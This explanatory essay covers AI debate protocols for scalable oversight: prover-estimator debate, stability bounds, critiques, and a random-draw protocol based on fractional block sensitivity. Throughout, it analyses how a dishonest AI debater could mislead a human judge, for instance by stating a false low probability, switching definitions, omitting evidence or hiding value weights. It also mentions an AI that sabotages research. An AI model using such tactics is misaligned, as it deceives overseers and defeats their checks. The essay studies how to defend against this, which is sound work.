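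The rewards grow so that an estimator can't profit from an early lie. Suppose ρ = 4, there is one split, the main claim is true, and an honest prover knows the answers to all the subclaims. If the estimator gives the claim a probability of 0.6 instead of 1, the opening draw goes against the prover 40 percent of the time, which saves the estimator 0.4/16 = 0.025.

If the estimator then gives correct probabilities for the subclaims, they contradict the 0.6, and the prover earns 0.4/4 = 0.1. The estimator can avoid the contradiction by adjusting the subclaim probabilities until they combine to 0.6. But if the argument is no more sensitive than ρ = 4 allows, at least one of those probabilities must be off by at least 0.1. The prover picks that subclaim and earns 0.1 from the human's verdict. Wherever the estimator puts the error, it ends up 0.075 worse off than if it had been honest.

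### What a false 0.02 earns

Suppose an estimator that wants the policy approved assigns a probability of 0.02 to a harm like C, although such harms turn out to be real 20 percent of the time. If a human can judge C directly, the prover says "too low" and picks it, for an average reward of 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.18. If the estimator had said 0.2, a prover who knew only the 20 percent rate would have earned nothing on average. The false estimate therefore gives the prover a reason to bring C into the debate, whereas under the dropping rule it kept C out.

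The estimator could try to distract the prover with a larger error elsewhere, such as giving a probability of 0.5 to a cost figure that is right 80 percent of the time. The prover would gain 0.3 by choosing the cost figure and would leave C unexamined. But this decoy loses the estimator more than the lie about C would, so an estimator that cares only about these rewards won't use one, though an estimator that wants the policy approved for other reasons might.

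Small errors that the prover leaves alone do limited damage. In the base example, an error of 0.01 in the probability of C changes the expected value of approval by 1, so the judge can lose at most 1 unit. This protection weakens as the harm grows, because the prover's reward depends on the error in the probability and not on the harm. When the harm is 900, an estimator who says 0.002 instead of 0.02 leaves the prover a reward of only 0.018. The prover would gain more by choosing an error of 0.05 in some trivial cost figure, and the judge would approve a policy with an expected value of −8.2.

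The estimator also has no reason to say 0.2 if the prover knows more than the estimator does. A prover who knows whether C is true always names the right direction. Against such a prover, an estimator who says 0.2 loses 0.32 on average, while one who says 0.02 loses about 0.21. The prover would probably still pick C whenever it was true, since doing so would earn 0.98 against an estimate of 0.02. But the judge could no longer treat the estimator's number as a fair measure of the risk.

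A commenter on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain account of the protocol, raised the general problem of a prover that knows things the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the method needs some guarantee that the estimator knows what the prover knows, which might come from using two similar models and letting the estimator see the prover's reasoning. Irving expects a stronger or very different prover to find arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

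### A dishonest prover

A dishonest prover seems to have the better role, because it decides which subclaims exist and which one the human sees. In the earlier example of an obfuscated argument, one of 64 assertions was false and neither side knew which, so a critic who had to choose one to attack would almost certainly lose.

The estimator doesn't have to choose, because conditional probabilities let it give each assertion a 63/64 probability of being true and the whole argument a probability of zero. To earn anything, the prover has to show that one of these numbers is wrong. If it picks an assertion at random and says "too low", it gains 1/64 in 63 cases out of 64 and loses 63/64 in the remaining case, so its average gain is zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if the prover hides the flaw again in the next split, the estimator's typical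 error shrinks from 1/q to 1/q², where q is the number of subclaims per split.

The prover also gains little by leaving something off the list. Suppose it wants the chemical plant approved and lists the three safeguards without mentioning their shared power supply. An estimator who knows about the power supply will still give the correct conditional probabilities, so the prover has no wrong number to attack.

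If the estimator hides the power supply, its separate probabilities of 0.3 are correct, and this list gives the prover nothing to attack either. But the prover writes the list, so it can add "the power supply will fail" as a subclaim. A true estimate of 0.3 for that subclaim contradicts the estimator's 0.027 for a leak, and a false estimate can be checked against the human's verdict. The connection stays hidden only if both debaters miss it.

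Two other tricks are harder to stop. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* warns that a prover could define the same term differently in different subclaims. "Safe" might mean that the additive causes no deaths in one subclaim and no illness in another. Each subclaim could be true while the argument as a whole is invalid, and a human who judges only one of them wouldn't see the switch. Protocols with cross-examination can catch this because they require a debater to answer consistently across subclaims, but prover-estimator debate does not catch it.

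The prover can also steer the debate towards a subclaim that people tend to misjudge. One commenter gave the example of humans who always find negatively worded claims improbable. An estimator could try to predict the biased verdicts, but these may be inconsistent, so the prover could catch the estimator in a contradiction. Irving agreed that systematic human bias is a big issue and treated it as separate from the design of the game.

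### How sensitive an argument may be

Suppose the estimator's overall probability for every subclaim is within ε of the correct answer, which is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. The argument is ρ-stable if the aggregator then gives the wrong answer with probability at most ρε, however the errors in the subclaims are related.

Take a claim that is true if most studies support it, and suppose that two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, at least a sixth of all the studies must switch from supporting to not supporting. If each of the supporting studies has a probability of at most ε of switching, the expected share that switches is at most ε × 2/3. The probability P of losing the majority therefore satisfies

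P × 1/6 ≤ ε × 2/3, so P ≤ 4ε

and ρ = 4. An error of 1 percentage point in every study can shift the conclusion by at most 4 points, even if the studies go wrong together.

A narrow majority is much more fragile. If 50 of 99 studies support the claim, changing the result of any one of those 50 would overturn it, so ρ = 50. If an argument needs every step to be true, ρ equals the number of steps. For the chemical plant, the argument that there will be a leak has ρ = 3, because it fails if any one safeguard works. If at least one safeguard works, the conclusion that there won't be a leak has ρ = 1.

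Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a natural requirement for arguments that rest on fuzzy judgments. They compare it to the practice in medical and scientific reviews of leaving out each study in turn to see whether the conclusion still holds.

Arguments that fail the test can lose even when they are correct. Suppose the designers set ρ = 4 and allow one split, and an honest prover offers a sound argument with 64 necessary steps. A dishonest estimator gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and each step a probability of 63/64, exactly as it would for the obfuscated argument. The opening draw saves the estimator 1/16. The prover then says "too low" about any step and wins only 1/64, so the lie leaves the estimator better off.

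Setting ρ = 64 would fix this but shrink the opening reward to 1/4,096. Splitting the argument in two six times doesn't help either, because each split has ρ = 2 and the six factors multiply to 64 again. The debate is then no more efficient than one that picks a path at random.

### The theorem and its correction

The proof establishes two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can do well, and soundness means that a dishonest one can't. Write V for the prover's total reward. The completeness result says that there is a prover for which, against any estimator,

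E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

on every question where it knows the answers to all the subclaims and has a ρ-stable argument. According to the soundness result, for every prover there is an estimator such that, averaged over questions,

E[V] < P(the prover's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that the estimator can make smaller by using more computation. The soundness result holds even when the prover's argument is unstable or obfuscated.

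With ρ = 4 and two splits, an honest prover that meets the conditions on every question earns at least 1/64, or about 0.0156. A prover that answers correctly 80 percent of the time isn't guaranteed more than 0.0125 plus η. A developer can therefore watch the prover's average reward during training. If it stays well below the known target, either the prover is giving wrong answers or it can't find stable arguments for the right ones.

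The theorem also covers the outcome of training. Suppose the prover knows all the answers on all but a share ε of the questions, and has stable arguments on all but a share ε. If training gets close enough to equilibrium, the prover is wrong on less than 5ε of the questions, or less than 5 percent if ε is 1 percent.

The version published in 2025 passed the estimator's numbers incorrectly from one round to the next. It used conditional probabilities, which depend on the answers to earlier subclaims, where the proof needed marginal probabilities, which average over all those answers.

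The plant with one power supply shows how the mistake could hurt an honest estimator. The estimator correctly says that the valve fails with probability 0.3 and that the alarm fails exactly when the valve does. Suppose the random draw says that the valve fails. If the prover picks the alarm, the old rule carries forward the conditional probability of 1. But the human checks the real alarm, which fails only 30 percent of the time, so the prover earns 0.7 on average by saying "too high". If the draw says that the valve works, the rule carries forward 0, and the prover earns 0.3 on average by saying "too low". Averaged over both draws, the estimator loses 0.42 despite stating only correct probabilities. The corrected protocol carries forward the alarm's marginal probability of 0.3, which removes the prover's advantage.

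The correction also changed the definition of stability, which now limits errors in the marginal probabilities. The old definition required the conclusion to be less wrong than the worst subclaim, while the new one lets errors grow by a factor of ρ, with the early rewards lowered to match.

### Limits of the guarantee

Soundness holds on average over a distribution of questions, so both debaters could be honest on average and still fail on the question that matters. For example, a prover that is right 95 percent of the time could be wrong about the most harmful policies.

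The estimator in the soundness proof also depends on the prover, because the proof fixes the prover's strategy first and then builds an estimator to match it. The proof starts with equal probabilities for all combinations of answers and looks for a test that uses the prover's abilities to tell the estimator's answers from true ones. It then adjusts the probabilities to defeat that test, and repeats until no such test remains. The number of adjustments is manageable, so a suitable estimator of moderate size exists. But nobody could follow this procedure in practice, because each adjustment requires the true answers.

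Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update during training, so that the estimator has time to adapt. Li and colleagues later designed a protocol that avoids both the averaging and the dependence on a fixed prover.

The bound on the estimator's size also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per split, by the factor of 2^(3q) mentioned earlier. Stability is easiest to get from a vote among many studies, but many studies make this factor very large. Nine studies with six in favour give ρ = 3 and a factor of 2^27, or about 134 million. The bound also contains a factor of 1/η². To distinguish a prover that is right 99 percent of the time from one that is always right, with ρ = 4 and two splits, η has to be below 0.00016, which makes that factor about 40 million. These are upper limits from a proof, and a trained model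 might work at a far smaller size.

Developers can make an unstable argument stable by collecting enough independent evidence for each claim and taking a majority vote. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check. If nine studies use the same faulty data set, they can all be wrong for the same reason. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge shown three pieces of evidence could tell if they were independent.

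### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who had described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the formal work in a comment on the post but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of the problem. Barnes and Christiano had been looking for a way to tell dishonest obfuscated arguments from honest ones that look the same. A judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, so Barnes had seen the difficulty as one of completeness from the start. Barnes also said the new protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original post. The 64-step argument supports this, since the estimator can defeat the sound version with the same numbers it would give for the false one.

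Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving, replied that most people who knew about obfuscation probably had not seen it as only a completeness problem, so the result should significantly change their views. Irving agreed with Barnes's overall assessment and put more weight on experiments, saying that most later studies of debate had been too small to detect obfuscation. The post itself says that the paper doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments.

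Barnes also thought the stability condition excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. That was true of the 2025 definition. The corrected definition allows short chains, since a chain of three necessary steps has ρ = 3, but long chains remain impractical.

Soundness matters more than Barnes's objection suggests when a debater wants to hide a decisive crux. The dropping rule let a debater get a harmful policy approved with one false number, and a protocol that merely left the judge unconvinced would have prevented that. But if the judge blocks every policy whose safety argument is too delicate, an estimator that wants policies blocked can defeat sound arguments by the method in the 64-step example.

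Barnes thought the problem might still be manageable. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, or honest debaters may usually be able to find a compact and stable argument. In the OpenAI experiments, the honest side might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, a new protocol might detect whether the debaters understand an argument well enough to know which branch contained a flaw if there were one.

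Pfau suggested testing how often stable arguments exist by having models debate whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but the judge would not. A dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose. It is unclear what would count as independent evidence on that question.

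### Stability in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. Part of the argument compares the debate with an imaginary procedure that explores every possible sequence of arguments and counterarguments and has a judge rule on each one. The debate follows only one sequence and has to reach nearly the same answers.

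Because training only approximates the ideal debate, the developer must also show that small changes in the probabilities wouldn't change the outcome. The sketch leaves a blank where the evidence for this would go. It says that unstable questions would get no answer, which keeps the protocol safe but makes it less useful if many questions are unstable. One of its open problems is to design a protocol that doesn't need stability, perhaps by rewarding honesty instead of correctness or by converting unstable arguments into stable ones.

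The sketch also covers only settings where a few errors can't cause a catastrophe, and it excludes questions that involve value judgments. It wouldn't cover a decision about a food additive unless someone had already set the value weights.

### A first test with trained models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report the first attempt to train language models on the protocol. They used small Llama models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) and reading-comprehension questions about passages several thousand words long. Larger commercial models checked the final subclaims in place of a human. The estimator learned from the squared error of its probabilities after every round of training, and the prover updated its strategy after every fifth round.

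Neither debater learned its role. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed even though its average reward was mostly negative. The larger models did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims drifted from the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level even though it could read the passage.

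Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models learn from training, though they don't think it refutes the theory. Their experiment doesn't clearly distinguish that explanation from the weakness of the models, because an estimator has little to learn if the prover can't write relevant subclaims. The estimator's training also replaced the zero-sum reward with a direct penalty for inaccuracy, and the study appeared a month before the corrected protocol. The study included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so it provides no evidence about whether a prover would find and attack a false 0.02.

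## Drawing subclaims at random by a fixed rule

Prover-estimator debate rewards accurate probabilities, but it still needs a debater who can supply them. The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 doesn't require anyone to give a probability. One debater, Alice, answers the main question and breaks her argument into subclaims. A calculation gives each subclaim its own chance of selection, and a random draw decides which one is examined, rather than her opponent, Bob.

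Each round starts with a claim that Alice has already called true or false. She splits it into subclaims and answers each of them true or false. If the aggregator combines these answers into a different answer from the one she gave for the claim, she loses at once. Bob then calculates ρ, the measure of an argument's sensitivity that prover-estimator debate uses. If ρ is above a limit the designers set beforehand, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob draws a subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round, and Alice must keep her answer to it. After d rounds, a human judge answers the last subclaim, and Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

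Bob only needs to know how Alice's answers combine, not which of them are false, so he can play his part even against an obfuscated argument.

### How delicate an argument is

Suppose the debaters agree that a food additive is safe if the laboratory toxicology is sound and at least two of three population studies found no harm. Alice says that the toxicology is sound and that all three studies found no harm. Her conclusion fails if the toxicology is unsound or if any two of the studies found harm, but harm in only one study would not change it. A set of answers is a sensitive block if reversing all of them reverses the conclusion. The smallest sensitive blocks here are the toxicology alone and each of the three pairs of studies.

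The technical name for ρ is fractional block sensitivity. Ordinary block sensitivity, as Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, define it, is the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't share a subclaim. For the additive this is two, the toxicology and one pair of studies. The fractional version lets a block count in part. It gives each sensitive block B a weight w_B and solves a linear program, a problem of making one sum as large or as small as possible while other sums stay within limits:

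maximise Σ w_B over all sensitive blocks, with every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim, Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain it

The best solution gives the toxicology a weight of 1 and each pair of studies a weight of 1/2. Each study belongs to two pairs, so it reaches its limit of 1. The total weight is ρ = 2.5.

Every linear program of this kind has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. The dual gives a weight t_i to each subclaim instead of each block:

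minimise Σ t_i over all subclaims, with every t_i ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block, Σ t_i ≥ 1 over the subclaims in it

The solution gives the toxicology a weight of 1 and each study a weight of 1/2, which again adds up to 2.5. Bob divides each weight by the total to get the probability of drawing that subclaim, 40 percent for the toxicology and 20 percent for each study. If the conclusion is false, Alice has given a false answer about the toxicology or about at least two studies, so Bob draws a false answer at least 40 percent of the time.

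No other set of probabilities would guarantee more, because a liar could falsify the toxicology 40 percent of the time and each pair of studies 20 percent of the time. Whichever answer Bob checked would then be false 40 percent of the time.

For a majority vote, the program can be solved by hand. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, at least 17 of those answers must be false for the majority to disappear. Each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. The program also gives the earlier values of ρ = 50 for 50 of 99 papers and ρ = n for an argument that needs all n of its subclaims. In both cases, each necessary answer is a sensitive block by itself.

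| Alice's argument | ρ | Lowest chance that one draw finds a false answer | Debates needed per catch over three such rounds, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| toxicology and two of three studies | 2.5 | 40% | 16 |
| 66 of 99 papers | 3.9 | 26% | 59 |
| 50 of 99 papers | 50 | 2% | 125,000 |
| all of 99 papers | 99 | 1% | 970,299 |

The last figure is the full number of claims at the bottom of the argument, so the draw saves nothing when the argument is a long chain of necessary steps. With a limit of ρ = 4, the worst case over three rounds is 4³ = 64.

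Kulkarni and Tal relate the measure to the number of answers a checker has to look at. To be certain of a majority among 99 papers, a checker would have to confirm 50 supporting ones. If the checker only has to expose a false conclusion at least half the time, the number of answers it needs equals ρ up to a constant factor.

### Why a lie gets caught

Suppose Alice's answer to the main question is false, and let B be the set of subclaims she answered falsely. B can't be empty, because the aggregator gives the right conclusion when all the answers are right. Reversing only the answers in B makes every answer true and therefore reverses the conclusion, so B is a sensitive block.

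The dual gives the subclaims in B a total weight of at least 1, and all the subclaims together weigh at most ρ, so the draw lands in B with probability at least 1/ρ. If it does, the next round starts with another claim that Alice answered falsely, and the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, she has failed a check or is defending a false answer in front of the judge with probability at least ρ^(−d).

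This guarantee holds for every question and any strategy Alice might use, whereas the corresponding guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over questions. An honest Alice always wins if she knows the answers to her subclaims and can find a decomposition within the limit. Following the rules honestly is therefore a dominant strategy for each debater, meaning it is best whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

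A single debate has only a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, so it has to be repeated. Catching one with 95 percent probability takes 191 debates, each of which needs one human judgment. That is far fewer than 970,299, and training involves many debates anyway, but it may still be too many for a single decision. In the base example, 191 debates would use 382 units of resources to prevent a harm of 90. An argument that needs only one round would take 11 debates, or 22 units.

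These figures also assume that the judge never makes a mistake. If the judge errs 10 percent of the time at random, an honest Alice loses 10 percent of her debates, while an Alice whose lie comes up once in 64 draws loses 11.25 percent. One loss would then not be enough to disqualify her. The gap between the two rates would reach twice its standard error only after about 2,300 debates. If the judge holds the same false belief as Alice, running more debates doesn't help.

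Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. If every split in the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d human judgments to be right with probability 1 − ε, where d is the number of rounds. With ρ = 4, three rounds and 95 percent reliability, the checker needs at least 58 judgments. The bound applies even if the checker sees the entire argument and has help from an honest Bob.

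The proof is based on how often the checker examines each question at the bottom when all the answers are true. If the checker can make m judgments, there is at least one sensitive block that it examines with probability at most m/ρ^d. A liar can put the false answers in that block. The result assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different and that human judgment is a black box, which a protocol can consult without being able to inspect how it works.

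### Checking without an opponent

Bob contributes only a calculation and a random draw. The judge could run a program to do both, and then collusion between the debaters would not affect which subclaim is chosen.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the second debater. It studies computations whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers change, so a judge can spot-check a few answers, each chosen with equal probability. Li and colleagues note that this condition is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity. Their dual is more flexible because it can check some answers more often than others. For example, the toxicology is twice as likely to be checked as each study.

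*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version on votes about handwritten digits. An image classifier stood in for the human judge and voted on many six-pixel samples of the same digit. As the number of votes rose from 256 to about 67 million, the verifier still had to check only 74 to 80 of them to keep the chance of accepting a false result to about one in a trillion.

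The researchers had selected digits on which the vote was clear, and reversing the result would typically have required changing about 30 percent of the votes. The experiment measured how much checking was needed, while the protection against liars comes from a proof. Even so, the experiment supports the idea that the amount of checking depends on how decisive the evidence is and hardly at all on how much evidence there is.

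### Compared with the value of information

The dropping rule needed a prior and value weights, and a false number for either could keep C out of the debate. The random draw uses only the aggregator and Alice's true-or-false answers. If her case for approval fails whenever C is true, then C is a sensitive block by itself. Its weight in the dual is at least 1, so Bob draws it with probability at least 1/ρ, whether someone puts the chance that C is true at 20 percent or 2 percent.

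In the chemical plant example, suppose Alice says there will be no leak and claims that the valve, the alarm and the pump will all work. The aggregator is "no leak if at least one safeguard works". The only sensitive block contains all three answers, so ρ = 1. If there will be a leak, all three answers are false, so a single draw is certain to find a false one.

Each safeguard had a value of information of zero because we calculate that value from the judge's current beliefs. The drawing rule is instead based on the case where Alice's conclusion is false, and in that case the valve must have failed, however unlikely that seemed beforehand.

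Admitting that the alarm and the pump will fail doesn't help Alice, because her conclusion would then depend on the valve alone, and Bob would draw it every time. Hiding the shared power supply doesn't help her either, since nobody multiplies the three probabilities. But under this rule Alice can also lose when her conclusion is correct, because she has to be right about each subclaim she might have to defend. If she says that all three safeguards will work and only the valve does, she is right that there will be no leak, yet she loses if Bob draws the alarm.

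The rule requires a debate even when one isn't worth holding, so all hundred low-risk policies that the dropping rule sensibly left alone would be debated. It also makes a harm of 900 no more likely to be examined than a harm of 9.

Designers could make more draws when more is at stake, but calculating the number from the debaters' priors would let debaters use the original attack again. Suppose an argument has one round and ρ = 4, and the lie would let through 90 units of harm. At an honest probability of 0.2, the first draw prevents 0.2 × 90 × 1/4 = 4.5 units of expected harm, more than the 2 units needed to make it worthwhile. If a debater reports 0.02 instead, the draw appears to prevent only 0.45 units, so nobody would make it. The number of draws should therefore be fixed in advance or depend only on value weights set by the judge.

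### Misleading with true answers

The draw tests only the answers Alice has given, so it can't detect what she left off the list. Suppose 45 of 99 papers support a claim, so the majority is against it. Alice lists all 45 and leaves out 32 of the other 54. Of the 67 listed papers, 45 support the claim, and ρ is 45/12 = 3.75, which is below the limit of 4. Every answer on the list is true, so no number of draws will reveal the omission.

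The definition of an aggregator excludes this trick in principle, because true answers must lead to the true conclusion, but somebody still has to notice that the list is incomplete. The rules could require Alice to add the subclaim "this list contains every relevant paper". The conclusion would depend entirely on that subclaim, so the subclaim would have a weight of 1 and raise ρ to 4.75. Bob would draw it 21 percent of the time. But the designers would have to raise the limit on ρ to about 5, and the worst case over three rounds would grow from 64 debates per catch to 125.

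In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe how even a debater who has to reach the correct verdict can often choose which true claims to present, in what order and how to frame them. The debater can use these choices to influence what the judge believes about something else. For Alice, the obvious place to do this is the list of subclaims, so an opponent who objects to omissions is still useful even if a program draws from it.

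An aggregator can also contain an unstated value judgment. Suppose the agreed rule is to approve an additive if most of the listed considerations favour it. Alice lists cheaper food, longer shelf life, less waste, new jobs and the absence of liver damage. She truthfully says that the first four favour approval and admits that the additive damages the liver. The rule therefore approves the additive, and ρ is only 2. The policy passes every check because the rule gives liver damage the same weight as shelf life.

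Alice can't change the agreed aggregator to suit her answers, but this protects the judge only if the judge looks for hidden weights before the debate starts. The effect of a rule such as "most considerations" depends on a list that Alice will write later, even though the rule sounds neutral.

**Delicate arguments.** The sound 64-step argument that failed in prover-estimator debate also fails here. Its ρ of 64 is far above a limit of 4, so Alice loses as soon as she presents it. Distrusting such an argument makes sense when each step is a fuzzy human judgment, but every step in a mathematical proof can be exact. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest verifying the mathematical subclaims with software and leaving the rest to debate.

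Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making conclusions more robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps against mistakes scattered at random, but it doesn't make a long chain easier to check against a liar, who can put false answers where they do the most damage. If three people answer each of the 64 steps, a liar needs two false answers among 192 instead of one among 64. By the same linear program, ρ rises from 64 to 96.

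### Putting a decision into true-or-false form

Li and colleagues' protocol is for yes-or-no questions, while the base example compares expected values. In the simplest translation, Alice claims that approval is better than rejection. Her subclaims are the facts this claim depends on, and the aggregator contains the value weights the judge has set.

*Separating QMA from the QCMA Hierarchy via a Switching Lemma for Polynomials* (2026) gives a version of the linear program for functions whose result is a number. In this version, the weights of the subclaims in a block must add up to at least the amount by which reversing the block changes the result. Dividing these weights by the margin, the distance between the claimed value and the point where the options are equally good, gives drawing weights for a decision. A block that changes the decision must move the value by at least the margin, so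 its drawing weights add up to at least 1, as the dual requires.

Suppose the benefit of 10 in the base example consists of three separate benefits worth 5, 3 and 2. Alice says that all three are real and that C is false, so approval has a value of 10. If C is true, the value is −90, a change of 100. Dividing the change each subclaim could make by the margin of 10 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the benefits and 10 for C. A weight above 1 is never necessary, so C's can be cut to 1. The weights then total 2, so Bob draws C half the time and the three benefits 25, 15 and 10 percent of the time.

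In this form, misstating the harm as 8 instead of 90 no longer keeps C out of the debate. C would keep its weight of 1 because only the sign of the result matters, and approval would still be worse than rejection if C were true. But understating the harm is still dangerous when the benefits occur whether or not the harm does. If the aggregator subtracts a harm of 8 from a benefit of 10, Alice can admit that C is true and still win approval, with a value of 2.

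Close decisions tend to fail the sensitivity check. If twenty small benefits worth 0.5 each have to outweigh an admitted harm of 9.5, losing any one of them removes the advantage, and ρ is at least 20. Rejecting this policy loses only 0.5. Rejecting a policy supported by a long chain of reasoning can lose much more, because that policy may be very valuable. Rejecting an argument also doesn't show that the other option is better, so somebody has to decide beforehand what happens when neither side has a stable argument.

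The more serious loss is that answers can't express degrees. A debate may be able to establish whether a valve has a defect, but if the best anyone can know is that it will fail with probability 0.3, Alice has to make claims about probabilities instead. She might say that the valve fails with probability at most 0.3, and that once it has failed, the alarm fails with probability at most 0.3. A leak then has a probability of at most 0.09, below the break-even probability of 0.1. The argument needs both subclaims, so ρ = 2. If the safeguards share a power supply, the second subclaim is false, and Bob draws it half the time.

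The judge would then have to decide whether a probability is really at most 0.3, and a single outcome can't show that. An older protocol, which Holland and colleagues restate, lets a debater give a probability for each step. If the opponent objects, the verifier estimates the true probability by taking many independent samples of the same judgment. With moderate sensitivity (K = 1 in the protocol's notation), the constants in the proof require at least about 20 million samples.

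Thresholds also hide how wrong an answer is. If Alice falsely says that C has a probability below 0.1, the true figure could be 0.101 or 0.9. Approval would lose 0.1 units in the first case and 80 in the second, but the draw is equally likely to catch her in both.
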